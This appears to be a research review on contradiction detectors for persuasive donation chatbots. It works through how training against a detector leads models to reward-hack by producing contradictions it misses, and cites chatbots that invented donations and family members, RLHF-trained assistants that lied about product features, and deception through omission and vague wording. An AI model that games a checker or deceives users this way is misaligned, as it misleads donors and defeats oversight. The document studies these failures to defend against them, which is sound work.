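Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an NLI-style reward in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* and warned that summaries could become less informative or copy more of the source. *CLARity* (2025) found that very small language models make poor consistency checkers because they miss inconsistencies that the trained model can exploit. Larger models can still accept a plausible shortcut if they don't know the subject.

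Most of these models exploited the reward by writing less or drifting off topic. A persuader could also use contradictions that persuade people but that the detector misses.

### When persuasive contradictions escape the detector

Suppose 80% of a donation chatbot's replies are consistent, 15% are contradictions that the detector catches, and 5% are contradictions it misses. The detector then catches three-quarters of contradictions, about the same share as Nie and colleagues' best detector. Suppose also that contradictions are more persuasive than consistent replies, perhaps because they include false claims to have donated. Each contradiction adds 1 point for persuasion, and each flag subtracts 2.

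For a KL weight β, the policy with the best balance of reward and KL charge is

p(s) = q(s) · e^(R(s)/β) / Z

where q is the original policy, R is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, the results are:

| Reply | Share before | Reward | Multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 80% | 0 | 1 | 67.2% |
| Caught contradiction | 15% | −1 | 0.14 | 1.7% |
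| Missed contradiction | 5% | +1 | 7.39 | 31.1% |

The detector's flags fall from 15% to 1.7%, which looks like a great success. But contradictions have risen from 20% to 33% of replies.

A harsher penalty for flagged replies barely helps. Even with an infinite penalty, 32% of replies would still be contradictions, because the penalty doesn't apply to contradictions the detector misses. Halving the KL weight would raise contradictions to 77%. The policy in the table has a KL divergence of 0.41, well below the 1.40 limit for choosing among ten candidates, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee that a policy is safe.

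Selection can do even worse. If the system generates ten candidates, discards the flagged ones and sends the most persuasive of the rest, it sends a missed contradiction whenever the ten include one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If it instead sends a random candidate that passed the filter, the chance of sending a missed contradiction is 5/85, or 5.9%.

Removing the persuasion reward helps training just as much. The best policy trained with only the penalty for flags contradicts itself in 6.2% of replies. In this example, whether the system favours persuasive replies matters far more than whether it uses the detector for training or selection.

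The example assumes that every contradiction is persuasive and that training finds the best policy. If users noticed contradictions and refused to donate, the persuasion reward would also discourage contradictions. But the risk is realistic. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* showed that training small models only to persuade made them fabricate more. A detector would miss some of the fabrications that contradict earlier turns.

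A better detector reduces the problem for both methods. If it caught 95% of contradictions, training against it would leave 11% of replies contradictory, and sending the most persuasive candidate that passes would leave 10%. Developers can also change how the system chooses among the passing candidates. For example, PersRFI's imitator learned which replies a human expert found acceptable. This is safer than ranking replies by expected donations.

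### Cost, updates and later turns

A small detector adds little delay when the system already generates several candidates. In Arora and colleagues' contradiction test, reranking increased the average time per reply from 0.195 to 0.203 seconds. Methods that used a separate classifier to guide each token choice took more than seven seconds.

An LLM judge costs more, since checking ten candidates at each of ten turns takes 100 calls per conversation if the judge reads them separately. A trained model needs no detector when it runs, but training it can require a huge number of checks. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) estimated that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to judge replies for 300 training steps would cost about $344,000. They instead used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which cost about $3,800. Training makes more sense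 for a chatbot with many users, because its cost is spread over more conversations.

A detector is much easier to update when it is used for selection than when it is used for training. Suppose developers discover that their detector wrongly flags replies that acknowledge a change of mind. If they use it as a filter, they can change its threshold or prompt before the next conversation, whereas if they trained a model against it, they would also have to retrain the model.

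Selection has a disadvantage over several turns because it usually judges only the next reply. If the chatbot hasn't yet mentioned its own giving, "I gave a dollar yesterday" contradicts nothing in the conversation and passes the filter. The false claim is then part of the history, so the detector may flag an honest reply later. Training on whole conversations could in principle teach the model not to make the false claim in the first place, because penalties for later contradictions would also lower the reward for that claim.

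Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If each reply independently has a 5.9% chance of being a missed contradiction, a ten-reply conversation has a 45% chance of containing at least one.

Training on whole conversations usually requires a simulated persuadee, which the model can also exploit. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier work in which a language model trained as a teacher could easily talk its simulated student into a learning style that was easier to teach. A persuader might likewise learn to exploit a persuadee that gives in too easily. A filter can work without a simulated persuadee.

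### Using both, with a separate check

Training and selection can complement each other, because training can make good candidates more common and selection can remove many of the bad ones that remain. PersRFI used both, but its experiment was too small to show whether the training helped.

Prasad and colleagues provide better evidence, although they worked on factual errors rather than contradictions. Their probes flag likely false claims in a model's answer and prompt the model to keep, withdraw or correct each one. Other probes score the withdrawals and corrections. These scores serve as the training reward and are also used to select the best of 32 attempts at run time.

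The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially. Another 13 came from fixing false claims, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. With the original model, the probes and inserted corrections reduced false claims by roughly 31%. Combining training with inserted corrections therefore worked much better than either alone, even though the probes caught only 56% of false claims.

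The model doesn't seem to have learned to fool the probes. During training, the probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model. After training, they selected corrections equally well whether they read the original model's activity or the trained model's. But Gemini supplied both the labels for training the probes and the final grades, so the model could have learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes without anyone noticing.

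Using the same detector for both training and selection is riskier when there is also a reward for persuasion. In the worked example, a system that filters the trained model's replies and sends a random one that passes would still send a contradiction 32% of the time, because training has already removed most of what the filter can catch. If it sent the most persuasive of ten instead, it would send a contradiction 98% of the time.

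Developers should therefore keep a separate detector for evaluation and never train or select with it. Suppose this detector also catches 75% of contradictions, but its misses are unrelated to the first detector's. In the worked example, it would flag 15% of replies before training and 25% afterwards, while the share flagged by the first detector fell to 1.7%. Developers could tell from this disagreement that something had gone wrong.

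*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this kind of disagreement in models that handle images and text. In several settings, replies whose reward had risen during training were especially likely to fail a separate check.

The detector used for evaluation needs different training data from the one used for training or selection. Two classifiers trained on DECODE may miss the same contradictions, and both would then show an improvement even if those contradictions remained. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a small Llama model to judge preferences during training and GPT-4o for the final evaluation, but both stages used the same basic method to check facts, and no people verified the results. For a donation chatbot, people should also read a random sample of the conversations, including those that neither detector flagged.

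## Which false statements does a contradiction detector miss?

A contradiction detector misses any false statement that is consistent with the text it checks against. For most detectors, that text is the conversation so far, so a persuader can invent a donation, a child or a disaster as long as it doesn't contradict itself later. Checking against outside documents catches some inventions, but it usually misses misleading omissions, vague answers and promises that nobody will keep. A detector can also do harm by flagging a persuader that admits to an earlier falsehood, because the admission contradicts what it said before.

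### Inventions that users rated as consistent

The transcripts that Shi and colleagues published include these three inventions. Each comes from a conversation that the user rated five out of five for consistency:

- PersRFI invented the daughter mentioned earlier, after also claiming to donate to Save the Children.
- A user asked the version with only the filter whether it had donated. It replied that it had given $1, and the user wrote, "Alright well I'll do $1 too".
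- PersRFI mentioned a hurricane that had hit Puerto Rico "last week". Shi and colleagues mark this as inaccurate and conclude that they need to do more fact-checking. The user gave $0.50.

The second example is the most worrying because the chatbot's invented claim about its own giving seems to have determined how much the user gave. The filter couldn't catch the claim because the chatbot hadn't mentioned its giving before, so there was nothing to contradict.

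A detector can even help a chatbot keep up a false claim. One of the five attributes in PersRFI's profiles is whether the speaker has children. Once the chatbot has claimed to have a daughter, its profile should record that it has children. The detector would then pass more stories about the daughter and flag a true statement that the chatbot has no children.

A more accurate detector would have the same problem. Suppose a human persuader who really had given $1 had the same conversation, word for word. The human's claim would be true and the chatbot's false, but a detector that reads only the conversation would get the same input both times, so it would have to flag both claims or neither. Developers could ban all claims of personal giving, which makes sense for software with no money, but that rule relies on knowledge about the speaker that isn't in the conversation.

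Even when a detector finds a real contradiction, it shows only that at least one of the two statements is false, not which one.

### What each comparison covers

| What the detector checks against | Example of what it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | Thanks for a donation the persuadee refused to make | Anything not on the list, and inventions that agree with it |
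| The speaker's earlier turns | "I gave a dollar" after "I haven't given anything" | The first mention of an invention, and anything that agrees with it |
| Written persona | A daughter, if the persona rules out children | Subjects the persona leaves out, and falsehoods in the persona itself |
| Retrieved documents | A wrong figure for the charity's spending | Most claims about the speaker's own life, omissions, and errors in the documents |
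| The persuadee's beliefs and a list of true facts | An omission that leaves a false impression | Facts not on the list, and false beliefs the persuadee already held |
| The system's own plans | A promise it doesn't plan to keep | Promises that depend on other people or on later changes of plan |

Which statements contradict a persona depends on what developers write in it. A story about a daughter fits a persona that includes a daughter, but contradicts one that describes a chatbot with no children, no money and no record of giving.

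VISTA, the claim-by-claim checker that Lewis and colleagues built, lets developers load facts like these about the chatbot into its store of claims before the conversation starts. Lewis and colleagues haven't tested this feature because their benchmarks didn't include any such information. A few sentences of background could cover many of the claims a donation chatbot is likely to invent about its own life.

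Unsupported claims can be much more common than contradictions. Of the 888 claims that people labelled for Lewis and colleagues, 213 lacked evidence and only 8 were contradicted. A perfect contradiction detector would have flagged only 8 of these 221 claims, or 3.6%. Some of the 213 may have been true. The conversations also weren't persuasion dialogues, so the share could be different for a donation chatbot.

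Checking claims against retrieved documents can also miss false statements about the outside world. If the claim about Puerto Rico was based on a real hurricane, a news article could support everything except "last week". To catch that error, the checker would have to compare the article's date with the date of the conversation.

### Omissions, vague answers and promises

In one conversation that Abdulhai and colleagues generated, a language model raises money for a charity that has helped fewer than 100 children. The donor asks for success stories from earlier projects. The model replies that the charity is in its early stages and has raised $50,000, but doesn't mention how few children it has helped, and the donor gives $1.50.

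An LLM judge with access to the true facts labelled none of the model's replies as deceptive. Such access doesn't help a checker much if it tests only for false statements in the reply.

Belief misalignment, the measure that Abdulhai and colleagues also used as a training penalty, instead tracks what the donor believes:

M = (dₙ − d₀) / n

Here d₀ is the number of facts the donor has wrong at the start, dₙ is the number at the end, and n is the number of replies. In this conversation, the donor had two facts wrong at the start and four at the end, and the reported score is 0.25.

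Abdulhai and colleagues' data don't support their claim that this score shows their measure detects the omission. The donor already believed at the start that the charity had helped 100 children. The two new errors were the beliefs that the charity had high administrative costs and that it wasn't planning a community kitchen. Since the kitchen was the main subject of the conversation, the second looks like a mistake by the model that estimated the donor's beliefs. The example also shows that the measure doesn't penalize leaving an existing false belief in place.

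Across 60 conversations, the measure still correlated better with people's ratings of deceptiveness (0.79) than did counts of deceptive replies (0.67) or false ones (0.61). The charity task had the highest belief misalignment of the four tasks but the lowest score for false statements. This suggests that a persuader can mislead donors without making many false statements.

Vague answers can also mislead. In another example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen. It doesn't, but the sales agent describes a "responsive panel that feels intuitive and modern". *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several misleading techniques. "Weasel words" are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim, as in "may help improve results in some cases". "Paltering" means using true statements to mislead, for example by praising an investment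 fund's past returns without mentioning its risks.

A vague statement rarely contradicts anything, so penalizing contradictions could train a persuader to replace "85% of spending goes to programmes" with "we use donations very efficiently".

Developers could penalize vagueness too, but people disagree about what counts as vague. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label these techniques, agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their LLM judge's labels matched the majority label 70% to 90% of the time, but a majority label means less when people disagree this much.

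Promises are hard to check because their truth depends on later events. In the charity conversation, the model promises audits and reports on "how every dollar is spent". Nothing in the conversation contradicts this, and the list of facts doesn't mention audits. Cicero's filter could compare promised moves with Cicero's planned moves, and REPO's judge deducts points when the agent offers services outside its job. A donation chatbot doesn't carry out audits itself, so its developers would need a list of promises that the charity has approved. Someone would still have to check later whether the charity kept them.

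### When the honest reply is the contradiction

Suppose the donation chatbot has claimed that it gave a dollar yesterday, and the woman asks, "Did you really?" These are the rewards for three possible replies if developers use PersRFI's values with a detector that compares each reply with earlier turns:

| Reply | Honest? | Flagged? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I did, and you could match it." | No | No | 3 |
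| "What do you like to do at weekends?" | Avoids the question | No | 2 |
| "No. I'm a chatbot and can't give money. I was wrong to write that." | Yes | Yes | −2 |

The first reply earns the extra point because it uses a persuasion strategy. Training on these rewards makes the lie more likely and the admission less likely. A filter would discard the admission before the woman could read it.

Rewarding whole conversations doesn't necessarily prevent false statements. The model can avoid contradicting itself either by never claiming to have donated or by never admitting that the claim was false. If the claim brings in donations, a reward for persuasion favours making the claim and never admitting it was false.

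*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in AI agents that use software tools to complete multi-step tasks. It distinguishes "belief-consistent" steps, which fit what came before, from correct ones. After an error, an agent can continue the mistake, which is consistent but wrong, or repair it, which is correct but inconsistent.

Researchers trained probes, like those used earlier to flag false claims, to predict whether each step was correct. Probes that used the model's hidden states, its internal representation of the text, worked well when the earlier steps were correct. But they scored at or below chance on a test that compared steps that continued a mistake with steps that repaired one. Using these probes as a reward could therefore teach an agent to stick to its errors. A probe that used attention patterns, which show how much the model draws on each earlier part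 of the text, did much better on the same test.

PAIR combines both kinds of information in two steps:

- s₁ = σ(w₁ · h + b₁)
- s₂ = σ(w₂ · [a, s₁] + b₂)

The first score, s₁, uses the hidden state h and mostly measures consistency. The second score corrects the first using the attention features a, and the training reward is based on it. The weights w and constants b are learned, and σ converts each result to a number between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues trained the first score on histories without errors and then froze its weights. They trained the second on histories with and without errors so that it could learn when to override the first.

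The table shows how often agents completed their tasks after training with different rewards:

| Reward | GTA tasks | ToolBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| Hidden-state probe | 13.7% | 38.4% |
| PAIR | 24.9% | 45.0% |

On GTA, the hidden-state probe did worse than giving no reward for individual steps. However, results varied by 4 to 6 percentage points between training runs, and each method had only three runs. Kim and colleagues didn't test persuasion, where reliable labels for correct replies may be harder to collect.

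A detector that reads text could instead make an exception for open corrections. It could keep a list of the chatbot's claims, like the commitment lists on the debate platform described earlier, and work as follows:

1. Check whether the reply identifies an earlier claim and withdraws it.
2. If so, remove that claim from the list.
3. Compare the rest of the reply with the claims that remain.

The chatbot's admission would pass this check. If the chatbot wrote "I've never given anything" without acknowledging its earlier claim, the detector would still flag the reply.

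But a reply can be phrased as a correction and still be false. A chatbot that says "I told you I hadn't given, but I actually gave a dollar yesterday" replaces a true statement with a false one. So the exception should apply only if outside evidence supports the new claim. For claims about the chatbot, that evidence could be the short list of background facts suggested above.

Developers should also penalize the turn that introduced the falsehood. Otherwise, a persuader could lie, get a donation and then correct itself without a penalty. No published persuasion system seems to combine these rules.

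VISTA already allows some corrections, though not the one in this example. If the chatbot gives a figure that conflicts with the charity's website, VISTA labels the claim as contradicted and leaves it out of the store. When the chatbot later gives the right figure, it contradicts no stored claim. But VISTA may store an invented donation as a personal experience. It could then label the honest correction as contradicted and keep the lie.

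### More persuasive, less accurate

The strongest evidence about persuasion and accuracy comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK and 19 language models. The researchers measured how far each conversation moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale, and used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims. That model's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

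Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

- Of eight prompts, the most persuasive told the model to use facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt. With this prompt, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts.
- That version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.
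- Choosing the reply that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive, from at least 12 candidates, added 2.3 points of persuasion for open-source models. It lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

The last method is a form of reranking, and it shows that selection can reduce accuracy even when the model itself doesn't change.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, true or false. The false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive, since the researchers found no evidence that they added persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. Telling one model to use fabricated information didn't make it significantly more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

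In the most persuasive conditions, models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is six to seven false claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one across all conditions. A contradiction detector would miss these false claims unless they contradicted each other or something else in the conversation.

Training a model to satisfy users can have a similar effect. Liang and colleagues tested a shopping assistant before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Users could see only the products' prices, so they relied on the assistant for everything else. When the assistant had information that the cheapest product lacked a feature the user wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to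 84.5%.

The assistant still seems to represent what is true. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice test. They found that training mainly weakened the link between those beliefs and the assistant's claims. Comparing a reply with these beliefs might therefore catch some false claims without outside documents, but only when the beliefs are right.

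Asking models to be honest isn't a reliable solution. In Abdulhai and colleagues' house-selling task, an instruction to be truthful lowered belief misalignment from 0.48 to 0.33 for Gemma 2, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score was higher with the instruction (0.75) than without it (0.67).

### Replacing inventions with facts

If false claims don't make a persuader more convincing, replacing them with true ones shouldn't make it less convincing. Furumai and colleagues' donation chatbot, PersuaBot, is a test of this idea. A language model drafts a reply, then the system splits it into sections by persuasion strategy and checks the claims in each section against the charity's website.

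When a claim isn't supported, PersuaBot searches for a fact that serves the same purpose. In one example, the draft included the invented story of Maria. A search for Maria might have found nothing, so PersuaBot searched for inspiring stories about children the charity had helped. It found Maha and Maya, two sisters injured by a landmine in Yemen, and rewrote the reply to use their story.

PersuaBot was one of the four chatbots in the 160-person study described earlier:

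| Chatbot | Claims supported | Persuasiveness | Honesty about being a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 94.3% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Fact-checking chatbot | 88.8% | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Plain GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Chatbot with hand-designed strategies | 79.9% | 3.3 | 3.2 |

PersuaBot was more accurate than plain GPT-3.5 and scored 0.4 points higher on persuasiveness, though that difference is less than two standard errors. In simulated donation conversations, it was either as persuasive as the language model it was built on or up to 0.3 points less persuasive. The fact-checking chatbot, which removes unsupported claims but doesn't look for facts that serve the same strategy, was less persuasive than PersuaBot. This suggests that replacing the claims with such facts matters for persuasiveness.

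Outside evidence helped less with claims about the chatbot itself. The honesty rating measures whether a chatbot avoids pretending to be human, as it would by claiming to donate every month. PersuaBot scored no higher on this rating than plain GPT-3.5.

PersuaBot also doesn't check opinions, and its facts about the charity come from the charity's own website. If the website leaves out something unflattering, PersuaBot can pass every fact-check and still give a donor the wrong impression.
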